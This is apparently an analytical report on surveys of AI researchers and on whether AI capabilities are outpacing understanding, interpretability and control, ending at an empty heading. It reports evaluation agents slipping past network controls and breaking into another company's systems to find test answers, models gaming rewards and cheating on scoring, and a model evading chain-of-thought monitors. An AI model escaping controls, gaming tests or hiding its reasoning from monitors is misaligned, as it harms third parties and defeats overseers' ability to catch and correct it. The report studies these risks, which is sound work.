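The median answer on trustworthy explanations is higher for 2043 than for 2028, when it was "unlikely". Fifteen more years of research could account for the difference, but so could the wording. The 2028 question was about typical systems, while the 2043 question was about "at least some", which a single unusually transparent model would satisfy. Even on that easier test, the median respondent thought it about as likely as not that any leading system would qualify in 2043, only four years before the survey's date for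 HLMI.

Most respondents expected AI systems that people can't fully predict, but not necessarily ones that people can't control, since some surprises are welcome. If a hospital asks an AI to shorten its waiting list, the AI might find a better timetable for the operating theatres, or it might remove patients who don't answer a letter within two days. The survey counts both as unexpected ways to achieve the goal, though only the second is a problem.

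The blogger thezvi complains that the answers are nowhere near a consistent set of probabilities, because some traits or combinations of traits imply others. He also can't see how unintended deception could fail to happen by 2043. He has a point about deception, because the trait requires only that some leading systems sometimes do it. That low bar also limits what the results can show, since a respondent who says "very likely" may be thinking of one model that misleads one user, or of systems that deceive people routinely. His claim of inconsistency is harder to judge from medians, because a group's medians can be inconsistent even if each member's answers are consistent.

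### How researchers rate the alignment problem

Some ESPAI respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that with highly advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The traditional example is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and found that his food did too. The respondents then compared this problem with other problems in AI. The preprint calls it the alignment problem, while the journal version calls it Russell's description of a key concern, which is closer to what respondents read.

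| Question | Range of answers | Answers in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the argument point at an important problem? | From "not a real problem" to "among the most important problems in the field" | 41% "very important", 13% "among the most important" |
| How hard is it, compared with other problems in AI? | From "much easier" to "much harder" | 36% "harder", 21% "much harder" |
| How valuable is it to work on today, compared with other problems in AI? | From "much less valuable" to "much more valuable" | Respondents did not generally rate it above other problems |

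Of the respondents, 54% rated the problem as at least very important, and 57% rated it as harder than other problems. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 rated it as more important, harder and more valuable to work on than respondents in 2016 did.

Researchers might call a problem important and hard but no more worth working on than others because they think it is too early. An engineer in 1900 could have agreed that air traffic control would matter enormously and still seen little use in designing it before there were aeroplanes. Some researchers also expect ordinary AI development to solve alignment, because a product that does the wrong thing doesn't sell. And working on a hard problem can be a poor use of the next year if nobody knows how to start.

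In the same survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. But the survey's examples of such research included policy studies and formal verification (mathematical proof that a program does what its specification says), so a person could want more of it without thinking highly of Russell's argument.

### Answers about control

Field's survey asked experts whether they agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly. Safety researchers firmly disagreed, and even academics and people in industry leaned slightly towards disagreeing.

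People may disagree with that statement for different reasons. Turning off a misbehaving AI requires that somebody notices the misbehaviour, that the switch works, and that the owner is willing to use it. A hospital that has run its admissions on one system for five years may be unable to do without it for a week. A respondent thinking of such a case would give the same low score as one who imagined an AI copying itself to another computer.

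ESPAI's list of worrying scenarios includes two about systems with the wrong goals. In one, a powerful system causes a catastrophe, and in the other, such systems become very powerful and reduce people's role in making decisions. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round, 46% and 43% of respondents thought scenarios of this kind deserved substantial or extreme concern, so a majority chose "a little concern" or "no concern" for each.

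According to Playtech, 30.4% of respondents to the Cybernews poll found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible and 7.8% not at all plausible. But most respondents expected the major dangers to come from how people use AI and from its effects on society. The poll and ESPAI's question on extinction through human inability to control AI both measure how likely people think a bad result is, not whether they think developers can control current systems.

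### How rarely surveys ask

None of these items covers how well researchers think they understand the systems they work on today. Most surveys of AI researchers collect forecasts, and the recent ones that don't are mainly about topics other than this.

*Expert Survey* (2025) asked people in industry, academia and civil society to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security by importance and how likely the work was to succeed. These ratings show where researchers would spend money, not how much they already know. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compares practitioners' and the public's views on AI's long-term impact, its benefits and the concerns it raises.

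Researchers could survey engineers more directly by asking about a system they know, with separate questions for each kind of understanding. The questions could cover how often the system's behaviour in use surprised the engineers last month, what share of its serious errors they traced to a cause, and whether fixing that cause stopped the error. The answers would be easier to check than an estimated probability of extinction.

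### What the international report found

The nearest thing to an agreed expert statement comes from the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a research review commissioned by governments and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. About 75 experts contributed to the 2024 interim edition, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The experts, not the governments, decided its content.

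The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* found that researchers couldn't explain how general-purpose AI reaches its outputs. This applies to single outputs as well as to the mechanism that produces them. The report also found that no existing technique could provide quantitative guarantees that an advanced general-purpose system is safe. That is a limit on prediction, because a guarantee is a prediction with a known margin of error.

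It is hard to guarantee through testing that a model is safe. Suppose a company tests a model 10,000 times and never sees it do anything dangerous. By a standard statistical rule, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous responses is below about 3 in 10,000. If people use the model 100 million times a day, that still allows up to about 30,000 dangerous responses a day. More tests would lower the limit, but it holds only if customers use the model as the testers did, and some will try to make it misbehave.

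The contributors also said they still disagreed on questions "minor and major" about what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. So people with quite different views of the danger were willing to publish the sentence about unexplained outputs together. That makes it better evidence of common ground than any of the survey results, although contributing to a report doesn't mean endorsing every sentence in it. The findings describe AI as it was in 2024, and fuller editions followed in 2025 and 2026.

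Public warnings from inside the companies often combine the accepted claim that AI systems aren't fully understood with the disputed claim that companies can't adequately control them. Jacob Coxon, for example, said that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to build systems they can't fully control or comprehend, the L.A. Times reports. Few people would claim to comprehend these systems fully, including those who think Coxon is badly wrong about the danger. But not knowing how the systems work doesn't settle whether the companies can control them well enough.

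### The case that current systems are controllable

People control many things without being able to explain how they work. Riders managed horses for thousands of years without neuroscience. A company can employ an accountant without knowing what he is thinking, because it limits what he can sign, has someone else check the books and dismisses him if money goes missing. The same methods work on software. An operator can give an AI agent access to one folder instead of the whole network, require a person to approve payments, log every action and cut the power.

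On this view, the agents that broke into another company show that OpenAI had weak security. They ran on computers that people owned and could switch off, so the remedy is better barriers, which security engineers have been building for decades. Today's systems also make many mistakes that people notice, which developers can learn from before the stakes rise.

The argument is stronger if change is gradual. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view that AI may turn out to be a "normal technology", with effects that are profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and slow enough for societies to adapt. If they are right, operators will have time to learn what goes wrong with each generation of systems before they depend on the next.

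This argument works well for the loan network and most uses of a chatbot, but it is weaker for agents. Agents become more useful as they get more access, so every operator has a reason to loosen the limits, even if they work. David Krueger, who heads Evitable, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, told the L.A. Times that people increasingly delegate decisions to AI, including whom to kill in war, and so hand over more and more power.

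### Why the case may not carry over to more capable systems

The main worry about later systems is that good behaviour might stop being evidence of good goals. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that AGIs trained like today's most capable models could learn to act deceptively because deception earns a higher reward, and could acquire goals that conflict with human interests. Developers train these models partly by rewarding outputs that human raters like, and raters can only reward what looks good to them. While a model is weaker than its raters, the easiest way to get a high rating is usually to produce a good output. Once it can predict which flaws raters will miss, it can sometimes get the same reward with less work by leaving those flaws in.

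Two AI systems could pass every test for different reasons. One pursues the goals its developers intended, while the other behaves well to avoid the retraining that follows a failed test. The statistical calculation above would give both the same safety rating because their test records are identical. An engineer who could explain how the systems work might be able to tell them apart, but observing behaviour alone wouldn't be enough, at least until the second system met a situation in which it no longer expected any consequences.

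The disagreement about understanding leads to one about control. People who think AI will remain a flawed tool can be content with testing and barriers, because such a tool doesn't behave better when it is being watched. For people who expect AI to act strategically, unexplained mechanisms become a serious danger and tests lose much of their value, because a system could behave well only while it is being tested.

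Ngo and colleagues' claim assumes that nobody puts substantial effort into preventing the outcome, so it doesn't imply that very capable systems are impossible to control. But Paul Christiano's warning, reported by Chivers, suggests that there may be little time for that effort and that a loss of control could be irreversible. The case for controlling today's systems relies on learning from failures. OpenAI could strengthen its barriers after its agents broke into another company, but this method works only when developers can try again after a failure.

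## The argument that progress has outrun understanding

Learning from failures takes time, and some researchers think AI is moving too fast to allow it. They argue that AI systems gain abilities faster than people learn to explain those systems, predict what they will do and test them, and that this gap is dangerous. The argument has three premises:

1. AI's capabilities are growing fast.
2. People's understanding of AI is growing more slowly.
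3. The gap between the two makes serious harm more likely.

The gap between AI progress and understanding can widen even while understanding improves. Suppose researchers can explain 30 of a model's 1,000 parts, or 3%. If they double that number every year, they can explain 240 parts three years later. But if models triple in size every year, the newest model has 27,000 parts by then, and the researchers can explain less than 1% of it.

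Some people who make the argument instead want people to understand AI well enough by the time it can do great damage. The share of a model that researchers can explain could rise every year and still be too small by then. A falling share could be harmless if AI never becomes that dangerous.

### How the argument has changed

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues, is the best-known academic version of this argument. It was released in 2023 and published in *Science* in May 2024. It reported that every year, investment in training the leading models tripled, chips provided 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and training methods became 2.5 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, the effective computing that developers can put into a model grows about tenfold each year. Only an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

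"Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress" argues that safety research is unlikely to catch up with capabilities research on its own. A company can make a model more capable by training a bigger one, but bigger models are more complex to interpret, so the same spending doesn't produce an explanation of how the model works. The paper calls on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Its argument is mainly about effort, and its evidence is limited because the share of papers on safety shows how many people work on the problem but little about how much they have found out.

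In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years interpretability will be a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. But he thought that AI systems equivalent to a country of geniuses could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He called this a race between interpretability and AI capabilities, though not an all-or-nothing one, since every advance in interpretability makes it easier to find a model's problems. Amodei acknowledges a commercial interest, as Anthropic hopes that interpretability will give it an advantage in industries that need explanations for decisions. He returned to AI's dangers in January 2026 with another essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommends it more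 for its remedies than its warnings.

More than 20 researchers took the argument further on September 28, 2026. Hinton and Bengio signed again, along with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity. They warn of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI takes over AI research and compresses years of progress into months or less. People may then have little or no oversight of the research, they say, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

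This changes the second premise. In the 2023 version, understanding grows slowly because few people work on it and the problem is hard. In the new version, it could shrink. People who withdraw from the research process may lose both the chance to notice problems and the know-how to fix them, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026), a Greek press report on the paper.

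The withdrawal has begun, if the companies' own figures are right. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI did 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, as it notes in its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. OpenAI reported that about 70% of its researchers use four or more AI agents. Outsiders may also find these systems harder to study. Of the 25 leading researchers mentioned earlier, 17 expected companies and governments to keep more systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use.

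The most urgent version of this argument so far comes from a series of lectures by Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. Chivers notes that Christiano had long believed AI would take off fairly gradually and people would make it safe. Christiano (2026) says in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that much faster gains are likely within a year or two, and that no proposed fix for AI systems that cheat and lie is reliable yet. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about one half if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

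### How fast capabilities are growing

METR measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, a sixtyfold rise in 29 months. METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, while Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months.

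The measure stopped working well in 2026. METR could say only that Anthropic's Mythos model had a horizon of at least 16 hours, because METR's tasks are too short to measure longer horizons reliably. A correction in March also cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. A model that succeeds half the time is also a poor substitute for a worker. If an employer needs a 99% success rate, the longest task it can safely give the model is much shorter than the horizon suggests.

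Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 update, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, stayed close to the trend. The points have no meaning outside the index, so a 14-point rise can't be compared with a gain in anything else, including understanding.

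METR's measure grows by doubling and Epoch's by a steady number of points, so they give different impressions of whether progress is accelerating. But the first premise requires only that progress be fast. Both measures show this, as does the record of forecasters whose benchmark predictions were too low.

### Why understanding has no unit

Nobody publishes a similar chart for understanding, partly because understanding covers the separate abilities described earlier, such as predicting a system's behaviour, explaining one output and explaining the mechanism. One can improve while another gets worse. A company might get better at predicting how often its model makes mistakes while a new design makes each mistake harder to explain, and there is no obvious way to combine the two into one measure.

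Even when researchers can find concepts inside a model, they don't know how many there are in total. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more, in which case Anthropic had found about 3% of Sonnet's concepts at most. The newest models are larger and more complicated.

A complete list of a model's concepts wouldn't explain the model either, just as owning a dictionary of a foreign language doesn't mean you can follow a conversation in it. Amodei raises this problem about his own company's work. If researchers knew every concept in a model, he writes, "So what?" They would still need to show that this knowledge helps them find and fix a fault.

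Nobody can measure understanding directly, so people argue about the second premise using indirect measures, mainly the results of interpretability research, how well people can follow the reasoning models write down, and how long tests remain useful.

### Looking inside models

Researchers first hoped that each artificial neuron would represent one concept. In image models, some did, such as a neuron that responded to cars by detecting the wheels underneath. In language models, most neurons respond to many unrelated words and ideas, because a model can store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Amodei writes that this mixing blocked progress for a while.

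Researchers got around this problem with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. They train a second network to rewrite the model's internal activity as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very long list. They then look at which texts activate each feature, and many features match something a person would recognise, such as hedging or hesitating. They can also turn a feature up or down to see whether it does what they think. When Anthropic turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

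More recent work traces how features affect one another. If someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, researchers can watch the Dallas feature trigger a Texas feature, which combines with "capital" to produce Austin. This shows how the model reaches its answer, but Amodei says researchers have found only a small number of these "circuits", by hand, and that a model may contain millions.

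In July 2026, Anthropic researchers reported that language models seem to develop something like a shared workspace, a small part of their internal activity that a model can describe in words and use for deliberate reasoning. The idea comes from a theory of human consciousness in which many specialised brain processes pass information through one central hub. If the finding holds up, researchers would know where to look for what a model could report about itself. It would also mean that much of the processing happens outside the workspace, so asking a model about its reasons wouldn't reveal everything that led to its answer.

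The best evidence that interpretability has practical value comes from an exercise at Anthropic. One team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Unlike a company testing a new model, though, they knew there was something to find. Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

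This kind of understanding has grown quickly from almost nothing. A year before Amodei's essay, nobody could find millions of concepts in a model or follow a chain of them. But these results can't show whether understanding has kept up with progress in AI, because the total number of concepts in a model is unknown.

### Reading what models write

A reasoning model writes out steps that researchers call its chain of thought. A person or another AI can read these steps for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't. In a 2025 paper, Pachocki, several OpenAI colleagues and others called this method valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

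OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that this worry is justified. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's model card, which describes "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Forkast, a trade publication, reports as an improvement that the model's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in Astra. This is bad news for anyone who relies on the reasoning as a check, because a model that can shape its written steps can also leave things out of them.

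Part of the concern is Astra's design. An ordinary language model passes the text through a fixed series of processing steps for each word it writes. A looped design like Astra's repeats some of those steps, so the model can do more work between words, and none of that work appears as text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until people could no longer follow the reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

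According to OpenAI's safety overview, Astra could evade the monitors mostly when testers instructed it to, and the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The company found no sign that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and it says that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety rules. But these findings describe how Astra behaved, and the drop in monitorability means that people would be less able to catch it if it behaved badly. That drop would become a large problem if Astra's successors were not as well-behaved.

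This is the clearest evidence for the second premise, because OpenAI measured the same thing in two successive models and it got worse. However, it covers only one company and one channel, and companies partly choose how readable that channel is. A developer could presumably restore some of that readability with a different design, with some loss of performance.

### Tests that wear out

Tests are the third substitute. People can find out what a model can do even if nobody can explain it, but only with tests that are hard enough. METR's tasks, for example, have become too easy. Another example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The best AI system scored 0.5%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

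On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9%. The difference came from the software around the model, which for the higher score used features OpenAI had designed to help the model manage long tasks. An evaluator who had run only the first setup would have concluded that more than a third of the test was beyond the model. Bengio and colleagues had warned in 2023 that tests can show that a system has a dangerous ability but can't reliably show that it lacks one, since it may succeed in a slightly different setting or after further adjustments.

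People at least learn something when models master a test, and old tests get replaced. But new tests take months to build, and in the meantime nobody knows how far a model's abilities extend beyond the old ones.

### The Hugging Face incident

The third premise is that the gap causes danger. People on both sides of the argument now cite the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

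OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of testing the cybersecurity skills of several models, mainly a highly capable research model that it used only internally. The models ran with reduced safeguards, behind controls meant to keep them off the internet. They got around the controls, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. Stan says about 1,200 agents reached the internet, more than the roughly 700 that took part in the attack.

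No human seems to have intended the attack. In July, OpenAI said the agents had acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", and Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking in Hugging Face's data for answers to the test. A Hugging Face employee who studied the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

One reading of the Hugging Face breach is that OpenAI had poor security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or didn't act on several warning signs weeks before the breach. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, identifies significant gaps in monitoring and governance. Following up an alarm doesn't require a theory of neural networks, and if OpenAI had responded to the first warnings, the attack might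 well not have happened.

The other reading is that the company didn't know what its training had produced. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI itself concluded the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security, and that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. If the staff had understood in May that their agents treated barriers as part of the problem to be solved, they might not have relied on barriers in July.

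It was also hard to work out afterwards what the agents had done and why. OpenAI (2026) brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of its own models' actions. Researchers from the independent organisations METR and Redwood Research reported needing AI to analyse the events because there was so much material. Even with detailed records of what the agents wrote to each other, the explanation of their motive changed within a month. According to METR's August report, the agents seemed mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal its answers.

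The independent evidence does not cover the point on which the two readings differ. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only July 7 to July 13. They could study the attack, but the claim that the behaviour formed in May, and that it was partly a failure of alignment, comes from OpenAI. A company might prefer that account because it makes the event look like an unsolved scientific problem that its rivals also face, but it is also an admission that the company's training went wrong.

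Christiano's interpretation doesn't fully support either reading. He says that current training methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. On this view, people understand the cause quite well, at least in outline, but lack a remedy. He also thinks that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take full control.

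The incident is therefore good evidence that capabilities outran safeguards at one leading company, but weaker evidence that missing understanding was the reason, because better monitoring might also have prevented it. The wider record is similarly ambiguous. Olson (2026) reports in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these cases aren't known to have caused harm, and we can't tell how often the models misbehave without knowing how many tasks they performed.

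### Engines and medicines

Steam engines ran for more than a century before anyone worked out the laws of thermodynamics. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, but scientists still can't fully explain how they cause unconsciousness. So a critic can accept that nobody understands AI and ask why that should matter more than it did for engines. Amodei overstates the case when he calls the ignorance about AI "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". His own footnote lists economies, snowflakes and the development of the human brain as systems that people understand in principle but not in detail.

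The history of engines is less comforting than it sounds, however. Boilers exploded often, and in 1865 an explosion on the American steamboat *Sultana* killed more than a thousand people. Steam power became safe because engineers studied the failures and governments and insurers imposed inspections. This was possible because people could still build better boilers after each explosion, whereas a permanent loss of control over AI would leave no chance to correct the mistake.

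Some researchers also fear that a strategic AI would behave better during an inspection, which a boiler can't do. The comparison with boilers therefore works for a program that sorts photographs, but not for an AI that can recognise an inspection and has a reason to pass it.

### Good enough tests

Perhaps nobody needs to explain how an AI system works if the tests of it are reliable. Regulators don't ask aircraft makers to explain every event inside an engine. In aviation and medical devices, companies write a safety case, a structured argument that a product is safe enough, supported by evidence and made up of claims that others can prove wrong. Bengio and colleagues want AI developers to do the same, which would require developers to show that a system is safe, instead of requiring regulators to show that it is dangerous.

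A safety case for a weak system can rest on what the system can't do. If a model fails every test of hacking by a wide margin, its developer can argue that it won't break into a bank, whatever its goals. This argument stops working once the model learns to hack. The developer then has to show that the model won't break into a bank even though it could, which requires evidence about its tendencies. Bengio and colleagues doubt that behavioural tests can provide this evidence for advanced systems, because a system might behave differently when it detects a test.

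The objection therefore holds for systems with limited abilities and weakens as abilities grow. It has already weakened in cybersecurity, where OpenAI classes Astra's capabilities as critical. OpenAI can no longer argue that the model is safe because it can't attack well-protected systems, so it has to rely on restricted access, monitoring and evidence that the model behaves well. Monitoring depends partly on the model's written reasoning, which has become harder to read.

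### AI that studies AI

AI could also help people catch up. Anthropic already uses AI to label the features it finds in its models. If a person needed one minute to label each of the 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, the job would take about 250 working years. METR and Redwood would have struggled to analyse the Hugging Face incident without AI. According to InfoCom, Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, who signed both the 2023 and the 2026 papers, thinks that monitoring AI agents already requires AI because people can't do enough of it.

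The second premise depends on whether AI speeds up safety research more than it speeds up everything else. In 2025, Amodei estimated that interpretability would need at least five years and that very powerful AI might arrive in about two and a half. If AI made both kinds of research ten times as fast, interpretability would still finish second. For interpretability to finish first, AI would have to speed it up about twice as much as it speeds up capabilities research, even with the dates most favourable to safety.

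Automating research with AI might help safety research less than capabilities research. A company can check whether a new training method improves a model by running a benchmark. It is harder to check a claim that a model has no hidden bad tendencies, and an AI with such tendencies could be the one making the claim. This is less of a problem for narrow tasks that people can spot-check, such as labelling features, than for an AI researcher that chooses its own experiments. Bengio and colleagues point out that people have to learn how to make AI safe before they can rely on powerful AI for defence.

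Specialists disagree about how big a change automating AI research would be. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the subject in July 2025. Its report describes some observers who expect automation to impair people's ability to understand and control AI, and others who see AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. If the second group is right, researchers will keep their know-how and work faster.

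### If progress slows

Slower AI progress would also give understanding more time to catch up. The September paper's signatories concede that an intelligence explosion is far from certain. Olson lists what could prevent one, including limits on computing power, research tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns and long training runs.

The last of these can keep progress from becoming infinite. Suppose each generation of AI builds the next one in half the time, starting at 12 months. The generations take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, for a total of 24 months, so infinitely many would fit into two years. But if every training run takes at least two months, the halving stops and a new generation arrives every two months from then on, which is still very fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) analyses this kind of mathematics and concludes that growth towards infinity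 at a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. It also identifies a neglected kind of growth that is faster than exponential but does not become infinite at any fixed date.

None of this removes the problem, because the argument doesn't depend on an explosion. Bengio and colleagues made it in 2023 based on the pace of growth they already saw. A slowdown would mainly give researchers more time. If very powerful AI arrives in 2035 instead of 2027, Amodei's 5 to 10 years of interpretability research could be finished first. But the extra time would help only if people do the research and interpretability doesn't run into diminishing returns of its own.

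### The weakest premise

The first premise is well supported. The second has not been measured well, but much of the argument holds without a measurement. Nobody claims that people can fully explain the best current models, and the drop in Astra's monitorability shows that understanding can decline from one model to the next.

The third premise is the weakest. It has to connect a lack of explanation to harm, and in the best real case so far, OpenAI's poor monitoring is another possible cause. Most of the objections about engines and tests are also objections to this premise, because the people who raise them accept that people don't understand AI but deny that they need to.

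Whether they need to depends largely on whether AI systems will behave differently when the systems think nobody is watching, which nobody has established. The evidence so far is partial. Astra can evade monitors when testers tell it to, and Christiano says that some models respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly, but neither shows a model that hides a lasting goal of its own across many situations. A critic who rejects the third premise is in effect assuming that no such model will appear before people could recognise it. If models' reasoning becomes less readable, it will be harder to tell whether that assumption still holds.

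## Whether experts want AI development to slow down

People who think AI is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it may disagree about what to do. Some want more safety research but would let companies keep building models at the current pace. Others want development to slow down. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A third group wants developers to stop building more capable systems for a fixed period or until they meet some condition.

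News reports often conflate wanting more AI safety research with wanting a halt to AI development, perhaps because people who want a halt usually want more research too. But many people who want more research don't want a halt, and a researcher can want a much bigger safety budget while hoping that AI will advance faster than it does today.

### Agreement on research but not on pace

ESPAI has separate questions on safety research and the pace of AI development. Grace and colleagues define safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems instead of making them more capable, and ask how much society should prioritise it compared with now. The share of respondents who wanted it to have a higher priority was 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023, and Portfolio reports 72% for 2024. Most of the increase came before the launch of ChatGPT.

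The proposal is easy to support because the question doesn't mention what society would have to spend less on, and some respondents might hope to receive part of the money. The 72% is good evidence that most of these researchers think safety gets too little attention, but it doesn't show how much they would give up to change that.

For the question on pace, respondents choose the speed of worldwide AI progress over the following five years that would leave them "most optimistic for humanity's future", assuming that any change in speed affects all projects equally. The 2023 figures below come from *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Portfolio gives the 2024 answers in three groups plus a figure for "much slower", so the 25% was calculated by subtraction.

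| Preferred rate of progress | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% | 9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | About 25% |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 29% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% | 34% together with "much faster" |
| Much faster | 15.6% | See the row above |

In 2023, slightly more people preferred faster progress (38%) than slower progress (35%). In 2024, the two groups were the same size, at 34% each. (The 2024 figures add up to only 97%, which is more than rounding can explain, so one of the groups may be a little larger.)

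The clearest change is that support for "much slower" progress nearly doubled. If about a quarter of respondents were asked the question in each round, as with several other ESPAI questions, a rise this large would happen by chance only about one time in a hundred. But the total share who wanted slower progress didn't grow. It looks as though researchers who already favoured a slowdown came to want a bigger one, and few others joined them.

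ESPAI doesn't include a halt among its answer options. Someone who wanted one would probably have chosen "much slower", so support for a halt was probably no higher than 9% among these researchers in December 2024. The pace that "current speed" refers to can also change between rounds, so a person who chose it both times might have been endorsing a faster pace the second time.

Respondents had to assume that all projects would speed up or slow down together, so they had no reason to worry that cautious companies or countries would fall behind rivals. The 34% who preferred slower progress were therefore supporting a slowdown that everyone takes part in. Presumably, fewer would support a slowdown in their own country alone. Some may also prefer slower progress but oppose the laws needed to bring it about.

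The two questions together show how misleading it is to treat support for safety research as support for a slowdown. In 2023, 70% wanted more safety research and 35% wanted slower progress. Even if everyone who wanted slower progress also wanted more research, another 35% wanted the research without the slowdown. (Different random subsets answered the two questions, so this is an estimate.)

Press reports have also described the pace question imprecisely. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* presents the 2023 answers as views on whether AI development needs a pause, though the question doesn't mention a pause. It also puts support for slower and faster progress at about 35% each, though 38% favored faster progress.

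### The October 2026 answers

The Cybernews poll of 103 researchers included a halt as an option. According to Playtech, 39.2% said that companies should slow the development of frontier systems, the most advanced models, 15.7% wanted a temporary suspension and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. These percentages would match 40, 16 and 26 of 102 respondents. The other 20 presumably include some who want faster development and some who are undecided.

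Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of respondents favour "slowing or stopping" frontier development. The total is correct, at 55%, but the phrase doesn't show that more than twice as many chose a slowdown as chose a suspension, or that the suspension would be temporary. Because there were so few respondents, the true share among similar researchers could be anywhere from about 45% to 65%, so they may not be a majority.

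Even the low end of that range is well above the 34% in ESPAI's 2024 round. Opinion may have changed, because the Cybernews respondents answered after the Hugging Face break-in and several weeks of public warnings from people inside the companies. But the questions also differed. Cybernews asked what developers of frontier systems should do, whereas ESPAI asked which rate of progress in all of AI would make people most hopeful. A researcher who works on medical imaging might want the largest language models to slow down and everything else to speed up, and so choose "slow down" in the Cybernews survey and "somewhat faster" in ESPAI.

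In the Cybernews poll, 55% of respondents wanted AI development slowed or suspended, while 29% expected AI to have a somewhat or extremely negative effect on humanity in the long run. So at least a quarter of respondents wanted a slowdown or suspension without expecting AI's long-run effect to be negative.

Some surveys don't distinguish researchers who want a slowdown from those who are happy with the current speed. In one that Tech Brew (2025) covers, four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour. The four in ten could include both groups.

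### What a signature can show

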